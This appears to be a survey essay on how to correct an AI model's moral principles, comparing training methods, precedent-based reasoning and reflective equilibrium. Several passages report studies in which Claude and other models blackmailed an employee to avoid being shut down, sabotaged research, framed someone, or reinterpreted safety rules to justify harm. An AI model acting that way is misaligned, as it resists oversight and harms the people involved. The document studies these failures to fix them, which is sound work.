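In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the question, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. The encoded question looks nothing like an ordinary harmful request, but the policy applies once the model decodes it. A training example for the hospital case would include reasoning such as "the son wants to spare her, but she still has treatment to choose or refuse, so I shouldn't help deceive her".

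OpenAI reports that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and two competitors' models. However, o1 was also better at reasoning than those models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

A newer method trains the model on documents about the principle, much as it first learned from books and websites. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) call this synthetic document fine-tuning in *Teaching Claude Why*. Another model writes thousands of blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and stories in which the principle comes up. The hospital's collection might include a nurse's post about the assistant refusing to help hide a diagnosis, a columnist's complaint that the assistant is too blunt, and a student's essay on which decisions belong to a patient.

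When Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about Claude's constitution into questions and answers, models trained on the conversations remembered the constitution less well. This may be because models get most of their knowledge from documents and mainly learn how to use it from conversations. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant recites unfamiliar claims about itself may therefore learn that the assistant makes things up.

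### Training Claude not to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, Claude handles an organisation's email and learns that an employee, Kyle, is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle stopped. In two similar tests, Claude had an incentive to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

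The researchers attribute Claude's misbehavior in the test mainly to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included little on how to behave when using tools on its own. Claude may therefore have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

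The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of situations much like the tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of situation with a prompt that also instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the decision to humans. They removed this instruction before training. The new answers contained more discussion of ethics, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

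| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, similar situations | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one, which the researchers generated without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects damaged boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It discusses its goals at length but rejects sabotage in a single sentence. In the other, an AI considers altering performance data to win an unfair comparison. It recognises that this would falsify records, and plans instead to document the problem and object to the unfair measure through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but a model trained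 on the second transcript also learns what to do about an unfair rule.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. The assistant won't choose a threshold, but it asks why an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only when the effects are small and easy to reverse.

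Training on such advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice considered blackmailing Kyle, rejected this as using private information to coerce him, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision. It also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

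Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is a sensible patch for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular trick for getting round a model's safety training. But they regard the blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure, which training on similar cases would probably hide rather than fix. By that standard, the hospital could patch an assistant that misread one laboratory's abbreviation for "malignant", but not one that approved of lying whenever the truth was distressing.

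### Whether the reasons did the work

These results favour teaching principles, but the successful examples differed from the others in more than giving reasons. The extra instruction asked for transparency, humility and deference to humans as well as careful thought, and it may have improved the answers in all these ways. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

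They also removed steps from the process that produced the advice. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. Leaving out an earlier step that made the users' questions more realistic raised the rate only from 1% to 2%, within the margin of error. The rewriting was therefore essential, but it may have changed the verdicts, the reasons and the general quality of the advice together. Deleting only the reasons from the rewritten advice would be a cleaner test of their effect.

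The advice also targeted the same fault as the tests, although it took a different form. To generate it, the researchers started from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own ends, and asked for related principles and scenarios. A hospital that trained its assistant on similar advice about comforting lies would therefore need to check separately whether the assistant had become more honest in other ways, such as about its own mistakes.

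A change with no ethical content also helped. Some of Claude's reinforcement learning used conversations in which people made harmful requests. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools useless for those requests, along with longer and more varied background instructions, Claude's behaviour on the blackmail tests improved faster. Some of the original fault may therefore have come from training on conversations that were too similar, which more varied examples could correct without stating any principle.

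### The same examples with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the reasons while keeping the examples identical. After a model learns to predict text, and before it learns from example conversations, their method trains it on documents that discuss its model spec.

Researchers wrote two specs that led to the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec based these preferences on liking affordable things, and the other on liking American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, clothing and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

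This is good evidence that the documents influenced what the models learned from the examples. Neither value is a difficult moral principle, but similar documents might teach the hospital's assistant why the lie about the cancer is wrong, whether because the patient would find out or because it deceives her.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests like the one with Kyle, where an AI agent learns from company email that it may be replaced. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each training conversation was a single question and answer, with no tools or company email to search. Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations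 that included written reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

The documents therefore helped a great deal, but the spec covered the same temptation that the tests presented. The experiment is better evidence that a principle can transfer from conversation to action than from one moral subject to another.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many conversations to do equally well, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents as with them. Both versions then misbehaved so rarely that the tests could no longer distinguish them. Documents about a principle may therefore matter most when examples are scarce,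 as they usually are for overseers who have just found a mistake.

### Explicit rules and explained rules

The constitution's preference for judgment over unexplained rules rests mostly on argument, and Li and colleagues tested part of it. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each one, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third specs were equally long, and they used the same amount of training data for all three.

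Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. They differed more in how often the models misused their own rules, by reinterpreting a safety policy to justify a harmful action:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| More specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Explained rules | 2% | 0% |

The hospital's assistant could misuse a rule in the same way. If it had learned to "protect patients from harm", it might argue that hearing the diagnosis would harm the woman, so the rule requires the lie. This argument would be harder to sustain if the assistant had also learned that the rule exists to serve the patient's own choices. A specific rule against false diagnoses would also help, but the assistant could still use the same argument to justify promising her an impossible cure.

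This favours explained rules, though less than the table suggests, because the table counts a pattern in the models' reasoning, and the more specific rules also improved the models' behaviour. The experiment covers five rules, two related models and one family of tests. A longer set of specific rules might do better in a field such as drug dosing, where experts know most of the dangerous cases in advance and judgment adds little.

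An overseer can also check whether an assistant has broken a specific rule, such as "never tell a patient that a malignant tumour is harmless", without deciding what respect for patients requires. OpenAI values deliberative alignment partly because detailed policies let it specify more precisely when a model should comply, refuse, or give a safe partial answer.

An assistant can also use the explanation for a rule as an excuse not to follow it. If the hospital's reason for honesty is that patients regret decisions they made in ignorance, the assistant could conclude that the rule doesn't apply to a woman with an hour to live, who will have no time for regret. Some people would call that good judgment. But if the hospital wants no exceptions for the dying, it would do better to write that down as a rule than to hope the assistant infers it from the explanation.

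### Training a model to find its own mistake

Overseers can train a model to say what is wrong with a particular answer and then correct it, instead of explaining a principle to it in general terms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may reject "shoot those immigrants" but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home". Both sentences express the same hostility, but only the first contains an obviously violent word.

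The researchers trained three small models to reason in five steps. Each model identifies the actions that a reply states or implies, describes their consequences, names the moral values at stake, judges the reply, and uses that judgment to decide what to change. For openly abusive language, the models follow a shorter procedure in which they find the offending words and remove them. Another language model wrote the reasoning in the training data.

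In one test, the models had to correct harmful replies, such as an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The table gives the share of replies that were harmless after correction. The diagnosis column combines the long and short procedures.

| Model | Trained on corrected answers only | Trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Trained on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 60.5% | 66.2% | 90.0% |
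| Llama 3B | 88.3% | 70.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 88.9% | 76.6% | 94.4% |

Diagnosis was best throughout, but its advantage over corrected answers alone was only two percentage points in Llama 3B. Ordinary reasoning was worse than no reasoning in both larger models. Training the hospital's assistant on reasons that did not identify what was wrong with the lie might therefore do more harm than good.

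Results outside ethics are similarly mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained with explanations did better on unfamiliar language tasks than models trained on labels alone. But Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that explanations sometimes made performance worse.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their models used the diagnosis or would have made the same correction without it. When they replaced the actions or words that the model had identified with random ones, the corrected replies became more similar to the original immoral content, so the model was relying at least partly on its diagnosis. They also gave the diagnoses to models without this training, which corrected more biased answers than when they were given the output of models trained on ordinary reasoning.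 However, the trained models had at most four billion weights, and larger ones may need less help to see what is wrong with a reply.

### Reciting a principle and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting it. They found that models that recalled more of the text also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

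But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained after training on good conversations, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a lot about the character it is meant to have without fully adopting it. The hospital's assistant might likewise describe the hospital's honesty policy perfectly and still help the son when he asks for its own opinion.

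Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash trained on documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After the researchers had spent many weeks working on the documents, training on them improved behaviour on most of four safety tests, while training on example conversations improved it on all four.

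Google DeepMind's experiments also show that teaching a principle can have side effects. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the researchers generated conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Nearly every conversation called for clarification, so the model saw few examples of when not to ask. Similarly, if every conversation in the hospital's training set ended with full disclosure, its model might tell patients their odds even when they don't want to know.

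OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose to behave well, including their reasons. The model then did better on multiple-choice questions about similar stories. But after it had also trained on reasoning tasks, it did no better on average as an agent than a model trained without the stories. In more realistic conversations, it did about as well as a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of story, so perhaps stories about the subject helped however the AIs in them behaved.

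OpenAI's experiment differed from Anthropic's in ways that could explain the disagreement. The stories did not describe OpenAI's model or its spec, and the researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's model may therefore have learned how some AIs behave without learning that it should behave that way itself.

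### Changing a principle the model has already learned

These experiments mostly teach a principle that the model lacked or followed unreliably. Revising a principle is harder, because the model must also stop applying the old one. Suppose the assistant has thoroughly learned "never state a falsehood", and the hospital replaces this with its rule about patients' own decisions. The assistant should now send the murderer to the wrong address, but it should still refuse to lie to the patient or her husband, and its advice on drug doses should stay the same.

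No one appears to have trained a model on a set of moral principles, changed one clause, retrained it and published a count of the verdicts that changed. Bai and colleagues came close in 2022. Their models had become too harsh and added stock phrases telling users they were valued. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading answers and did not count changed verdicts.

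In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B, trained before and after an amendment to an organisational policy. The amendment affected 32 cases, for which the two versions had incompatible correct answers. When the test prompts did not mention which policy was in force, the two versions produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs. Salas stresses that this is a single observation, and the models may have learned to look for the policy in the prompt. Still, a hospital could retrain its assistant on an amended rule and see no change in its advice.

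Researchers know more about the effect of changing a policy in a model's prompt. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that judge from a record of an AI agent's actions whether it complied with a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes across five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as intended.

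A change in the intended direction can still be a side effect, because some verdicts should not change at all. In the researchers' larger sample, human labellers gave the same verdict under strict and lenient standards in half the cases. If the 200 cases in this test had the same split, at least 41 of the 141 verdicts that DeepSeek-V3.2 changed should have stayed the same.

Changes in wording also affected verdicts. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the front without altering its meaning. In three of the models, this changed 6.4% to 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again. The most capable model they tested, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such increase. With a weaker model, overseers who rewrite a clause can't assume that every changed verdict comes from the clause's new meaning.

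A principle in the prompt is easy to revise, but it may also be easier for users to argue away. The best evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false factual claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and whether it defended the claim in a debate with another model. Prompts and training on documents both led the model to use the claims, but only the training produced beliefs that usually survived the debate. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed both tests.

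*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the advantages of both methods by training models to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated challenge the models still gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs learned from documents. If moral principles behave similarly, a hospital that kept its honesty rule in the prompt could amend it in minutes, but the patient's son might talk the assistant out of following it.

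Even training on documents had limits when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. After Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A revised moral principle might be similarly fragile if it contradicted views common in the model's original training data. The model could apply the new principle when advising a doctor, then call it a mistake when asked to review a hospital's ethics policy.

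Ordinary moral writing often supports the hospital's rule about deception, so the rule should be easier to teach than the false law of gravity. But a model could also argue for the old principle. When another model challenged the claims Slocum and colleagues had implanted, the trained model often argued back, citing details from its training documents. If the hospital had earlier used thousands of documents to teach its assistant that comfort matters more than truth, the assistant might argue for that view in the same way.

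## Methods that let cases and principles correct each other

The hospital's overseers may be sure that the lie to the cancer patient is wrong but unsure of any rule that explains why. They then need a correction that constrains later verdicts without waiting for a full theory. Ethicists have long worked this way. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe casuistry as a branch of applied ethics that settles a new dilemma by comparing it with earlier ones on which people agree. It is hard to decide which comparisons count and what to do when an earlier verdict was wrong.

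### Following precedent

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court's decision in one case constrains later courts. Suppose the overseers treat their own decisions the same way. They decide that the doctor should tell the cancer patient the truth because she has to choose or refuse treatment, and they state the rule that anyone facing a decision that depends on the truth should be told it.

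A week later, a patient's brother asks the doctor what illness the patient has. The brother is about to emigrate and would stay if the illness were serious, so his decision also depends on the answer. But the patient has asked the doctor to tell nobody. A court can distinguish such a case by pointing to a relevant difference and narrowing the old rule. The overseers might likewise add "unless the patient has asked for secrecy". A court with enough authority can instead overrule the earlier decision, which then no longer binds anyone.

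If courts could narrow rules however they liked, precedents would not constrain them. The legal scholars A. W. B. Simpson and Joseph Raz therefore set two limits. A later court may only add restrictions to a rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the case it came from. The exception for secrecy is allowed because the cancer patient had not asked for secrecy. A court could not add an exception for people whom the truth would distress, because it would have applied to the cancer patient and changed the result in her case.

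The philosopher John Horty's "reason model" describes a case by its factors, which are features that favour one side or the other. Each decision rests on a reason, which is one or more factors favouring the winning side, and ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case. A new decision is allowed only if its ranking is consistent with the rankings from earlier decisions. Horty proved that this test permits exactly the same decisions as Simpson and Raz's two limits.

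Here are the overseers' first two decisions. To keep the example small, lying and staying silent both count as not telling.

| Case | Factors for telling | Factors against telling | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patient | Has a decision to make | Distress; family's request | Tell | Has a decision to make |
| Patient's brother | Has a decision to make | Patient asked for secrecy | Don't tell | Patient asked for secrecy |

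Suppose two cases with factors *X*₁ and *X*₂ were decided in opposite ways, for reasons *U*₁ and *U*₂. The decisions conflict when *U*₁ ⊆ *X*₂ and *U*₂ ⊆ *X*₁, meaning that the winning reasons in each case were also present in the other. The first decision then implies that *U*₁ outweighs *U*₂, and the second implies the reverse. The two decisions in the table do not conflict, because in the first case only the patient's family had asked for secrecy on her behalf, and a request from the family is a separate factor.

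In one new case, the mechanic wants to tell the anxious driver that his worn brakes are sound. In another, a man with tuberculosis has asked the doctor to tell nobody about his illness. His girlfriend, who may have caught it, asks the doctor what the man has so that she can decide whether to be tested.

| Proposed decision | What it would rank higher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't tell the driver, because of his distress | Distress above having a decision to make | Ruled out by the cancer case |
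| Tell the girlfriend, because she has a decision to make | Having a decision to make above secrecy | Ruled out by the brother's case |
| Tell the girlfriend, because she is in danger | Danger above secrecy | Allowed |
| Don't tell the girlfriend, because of secrecy | Secrecy above danger and having a decision to make | Allowed |

The precedent rules out the mechanic's lie, which a patch would probably have missed, because the driver also has a decision to make and the only reason to lie is to avoid distress. But this works only if the two cases are described in the same terms. If the overseers had recorded the first reason as "has cancer", the precedent would have covered no more cases than a patch.

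Precedent does not settle the girlfriend's case, so the overseers may decide it either way, and their decision will constrain the next one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes judges in the same position, who appeal to justice, policy or principle to choose between readings that fit past decisions. The less a case resembles the precedents, the more these values matter. So in hard cases, an assistant that follows precedent still needs moral judgment that its overseers cannot derive from past decisions.

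Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to give machines norms in this way. Canavotto summarises the project in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar. The norms would develop piecemeal from different people's decisions about particular circumstances, and one possible use is a robot childminder. Suppose a father tells the robot that his daughter may skip piano practice because she is ill, although she has a lesson tomorrow. When his son is ill the day before a lesson, the robot may not make him practise because of the lesson. If the son has also promised his teacher to practise, the mother may rule that the promise outweighs his illness. The parents never have to write a general theory of when the children should practise, and neither can contradict the other's decisions unnoticed.

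The robot still has to recognize an illness or a promise, and a boy who doesn't want to practise may say he is ill when he isn't. Someone also has to choose the list of factors. Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington propose a way to do this for questions that people put to AI systems. They collect real questions from online communities, ask experts in the field which dimensions matter, use a language model to vary the cases along those dimensions, and have the public judge the resulting cases.

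### When a precedent is wrong

Suppose the case base already contains the assistant's original approval of the lie, with distress ranked above having a decision to make. The mechanic's lie would then be required, because telling the driver the truth on the grounds that he has a decision to make would contradict that precedent. The reason model doesn't detect bad decisions that are consistent with each other, so it extends a mistake to new cases as efficiently as a correction.

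When the overseers add their own verdict on the cancer case, they create a contradiction, and the model alone does not determine which decision to remove. Legal systems usually settle this by rank. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), a decision that ignores a binding precedent from a higher court is *per incuriam* (made through lack of care), and later courts can discard it. If the overseers' decisions outrank the assistant's, their correction removes any later assistant verdict that ignores it. An earlier verdict could not have ignored the correction, so the overseers would have to overrule it explicitly.

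A large case base will probably contain some overlooked conflicts, but Horty's original test assumes that it starts with none. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto generalizes the model to remove this assumption and shows that a case base can still constrain new decisions sensibly when some of its precedents conflict.

A more basic worry is that precedent may carry less weight in ethics than in law. A court has reasons to follow a decision it thinks wrong, since people may have planned their lives around it. It's much less clear why a doctor should deceive a patient today because somebody approved of deceiving a different patient last year. Even in law, theorists disagree about whether arguments from precedent have any rational force, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*.

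*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) weakens the constraint by having each precedent supply a defeasible argument, which holds unless a better one defeats it. The cancer case might support an argument for telling the girlfriend, and the brother's case an argument against, so the two attack each other. A further argument, that the girlfriend is in physical danger and the brother was not, attacks the argument against telling her. The model then uses a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung to work out which arguments a rational person should accept, roughly those that survive every attack or are defended by other arguments that defeat their attackers. This suits ethics better and keeps one bad precedent from compelling later verdicts, but a good correction no longer compels them either.

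### Learning a principle from judged cases

Precedents rank reasons one decision at a time. Anderson and Anderson designed a program, GenEth, to state the principle behind a set of decisions. An ethicist gives it verdicts on cases, and it returns a principle that agrees with all of them.

Their main example is a car whose automatic control can take over from the driver. For each case, the ethicist scores the two options, taking over and leaving the driver alone, on features such as staying in lane and respect for the driver's autonomy. The scores are whole numbers, positive if the option satisfies a duty and negative if it violates one. GenEth then subtracts the worse option's scores from the better one's. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules to fit labelled examples:

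1. GenEth starts with a principle so general that it counts every option as preferable to every other.
2. It raises the minimum score difference that an option needs on each duty, until the principle no longer favours the wrong option in any case.
3. If this shuts out the right option in some case, it adds an alternative clause that lets that option back in.

In the first case, an object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist says to leave the driver alone, which scores 2 points higher on autonomy and the same on everything else. Writing Δ for an option's score minus the other option's, GenEth learns this principle:

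Δautonomy ≥ −1

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist says to take over. That is 2 points better on staying in lane but 2 points worse on autonomy, so the principle gives the wrong verdict, and GenEth revises it:

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The second clause now permits taking over from the drifting driver. The first clause still permits leaving the first driver alone, so the revision corrects one verdict without changing the other. The new principle also handles a third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, without further revision.

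GenEth guarantees this only for cases the ethicist has judged. In a fourth case, there is a bale of hay ahead and another car close behind, and GenEth adds a clause about collisions so that the automated control takes over. Yet by Anderson and Anderson's own scores, the resulting principle favours leaving the driver in control when he is about to hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian is among their six cases, so the final principle gets that one right, but it has a similar gap. One clause favours any option that is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, and another favours any option that is at least 1 point better on preventing harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, each option therefore counts as preferable to the other, and GenEth treats forcing the car back into the lane as no worse than letting it swerve. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases can't cover everything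 and that more would refine the principle.

GenEth's developers tested its principles in four areas by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; excluding that person, agreement was 95 of 112, or about 85%. The training cases supplied 60% of the questions. The most disputed questions concerned whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade them, but most of the ethicists still agreed with the program on these.

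A mistaken verdict on a case can go unnoticed when it matches the current principle. If the ethicist had wrongly decided to leave the drifting driver alone, the first principle would already have matched that verdict. GenEth would have revised nothing, and the error would have seemed to confirm the principle.

GenEth does detect when two cases have identical scores and opposite verdicts. It then treats both verdicts as right and prompts the ethicist for a difference between the cases that was left out. Suppose the hospital enters the doctor's lie, which was wrongly approved, and the mechanic's lie, which was rightly condemned. Both lies spare someone distress and hide a fact that somebody needs for a decision. A busy ethicist, asked how the cases differ, might say that the patient is ill and the driver is healthy. GenEth would then add illness to its list of features, and the hospital would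 have a principle that permits lying to the sick.

The ethicist can instead edit or delete a case, and GenEth then learns the principle again. GenEth links each clause of the principle to the cases that satisfy it, so an overseer alarmed by a clause about lying to the sick can find the verdict that produced it. Nobody could trace Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs to its source in this way.

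### Reflective equilibrium

When a principle conflicts with a verdict, GenEth always changes the principle and leaves it to the ethicist to question the verdict. The method of reflective equilibrium can revise either one. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed it to justify rules of inference. Goodman thought that we amend a rule if it allows an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls gave the method its name and used it to defend his theory of justice.

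Rawls started from considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm, informed and trying to get the answer right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these may be general as well as particular, so "doctors should not deceive their patients" could be a starting point alongside the verdict on the cancer lie. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, gives an example from Rawls of revising a principle. The principle that the will of the majority is always just seems plausible at first, but it conflicts with the judgment that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience, and Rawls keeps the judgment.

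Norman Daniels later distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to judgments, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also brings in background theories from psychology, social science and elsewhere. These theories need support independent of the moral judgments under examination, because otherwise they could not count against those judgments. For example, a study of how deceived patients fare would have such support.

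Philosophers described all this in fairly loose terms until Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model. An agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and the model scores the pair on three standards. Account (*A*) measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Systematicity (*S*) is higher when the theory derives a lot from a few principles. Faithfulness (*F*) measures how close the current commitments remain to the initial ones. The total is a weighted sum:

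*Z* = *aA* + *sS* + *fF*

The agent first picks the theory that scores best given its commitments. It then picks the commitments that score best given that theory, and alternates between the two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a summary from Betz's research group, reports that the process always stops. This is because there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, and the agent switches to a new combination only when it has a higher score.

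In computer simulations, Beisbart and colleagues found that mutual adjustment can improve an agent's commitments, as defenders of the method had claimed. But the model contains no moral facts to check the commitments against, so commitments that improve by the model's standards may not improve from the patient's point of view.

A toy version, with invented and much simpler scores, shows what this could mean for a correction. Suppose the assistant begins by approving five lies: to the cancer patient, to her husband, to the mechanic's customer, to the dying woman whose son was killed, and to the murderer at the door. It considers two theories:

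- Comfort: a lie is right if it spares somebody distress.
- Choice: the same, unless the lie deceives people about a decision that is theirs to make.

Under Comfort, all five lies are acceptable. Under Choice, the first three are wrong and the last two are acceptable, since the dying woman has nothing left to decide and the murderer has no right to decide whether his victim lives. Account is the share of the current verdicts that a theory matches. Systematicity is 1 for Comfort and 0.9 for Choice, because Choice is a little more complicated. The weights are 0.4 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness. When the assistant chooses a theory, only account and systematicity matter.

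| What the overseers do first | Score of Comfort | Score of Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the verdict on the patient | 0.4 × 4/5 + 0.4 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 3/5 + 0.36 = 0.60 |
| Correct the verdicts on the patient and her husband | 0.4 × 3/5 + 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 4/5 + 0.36 = 0.68 |
| Correct the verdict on the patient, and set aside those on the husband and the mechanic | 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 = 0.67 | 0.4 × 3/3 + 0.36 = 0.76 |

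After a single correction, the assistant chooses Comfort. When it then reconsiders its verdicts, it finds that going back to approving the lie to the patient would gain 0.08 in account and lose only 0.04 in faithfulness, so it undoes the correction. After two corrections, it chooses Choice, and by the same arithmetic it changes its verdict on the mechanic's lie, which nobody had corrected.

The third row corresponds to Rawls's filter. If the overseers learn that the assistant got its views on comforting lies from clinics where doctors softened diagnoses to avoid awkward conversations, they have a reason to set the related verdicts aside before starting. One correction is then enough. This also partly answers an old objection by R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, that reflective equilibrium only systematizes the prejudices people start with. Brophy replies that filtering and background theories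 can expose a prejudice. They can, but only if someone knows where the verdicts came from, which is usually hard to find out with a trained model.

The weights matter too, and different overseers may start from different verdicts. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community of agents who were each certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. A hospital whose doctors, chaplains and lawyers all reflect carefully should therefore expect several coherent policies on lying, and will need some other way to choose one.

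### Coherence in language models

Brophy argues that developers who align language models already do something like this. They start from messy human judgments, filter them, propose principles and test the results. Brophy's main criticism of Constitutional AI is that the model's answers cannot change the constitution. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since rewritten their documents, so answers can lead to changes in the principles, but people make those changes between one model and the next.

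In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a way for a language model to do more of the adjusting itself, and connect it with reflective equilibrium. They call a set of answers coherent if the answers make one another probable according to the model. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to condemning the doctor's lie and, given that verdict, 0.8 to condemning the mechanic's. The joint probability of condemning both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the joint probability of condemning the doctor's lie and approving the mechanic's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Coherence is the logarithm of the joint probability, so the first pair is more coherent.

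With thousands of questions, there are far too many combinations of answers to check. Qiu and colleagues instead start with some answer to every question, pick one question, have the model answer it again in light of all its other answers, and repeat. Under mild conditions, this process eventually favours highly coherent sets of answers. They show that debate between models, a method developers use to improve answers without outside feedback, is a special case of this process.

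The model's search for coherence could extend a correction from one case to others. If overseers supply the right verdict on the doctor's lie, the model may also correct its verdict on the mechanic's, without a stated principle or list of factors. But Qiu and colleagues' objective weighs agreement with supplied answers against coherence, so a single correction can be outweighed, as it was in the toy version of reflective equilibrium.

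Their main theorem's guarantee about worst-case accuracy also depends on pretraining, and is strongest when the pretrained model closely matches the source of the right answers. A close match is a reasonable hope for arithmetic. But on whether to comfort patients with lies, the model learned from many people who disagree, and if most of them approve of such lies, the most coherent set of answers may include approval too. Qiu and colleagues' preliminary experiments found coherence a better guide to truthfulness than asking a language model to judge the answers, but they don't settle whether it is a good guide to morals.

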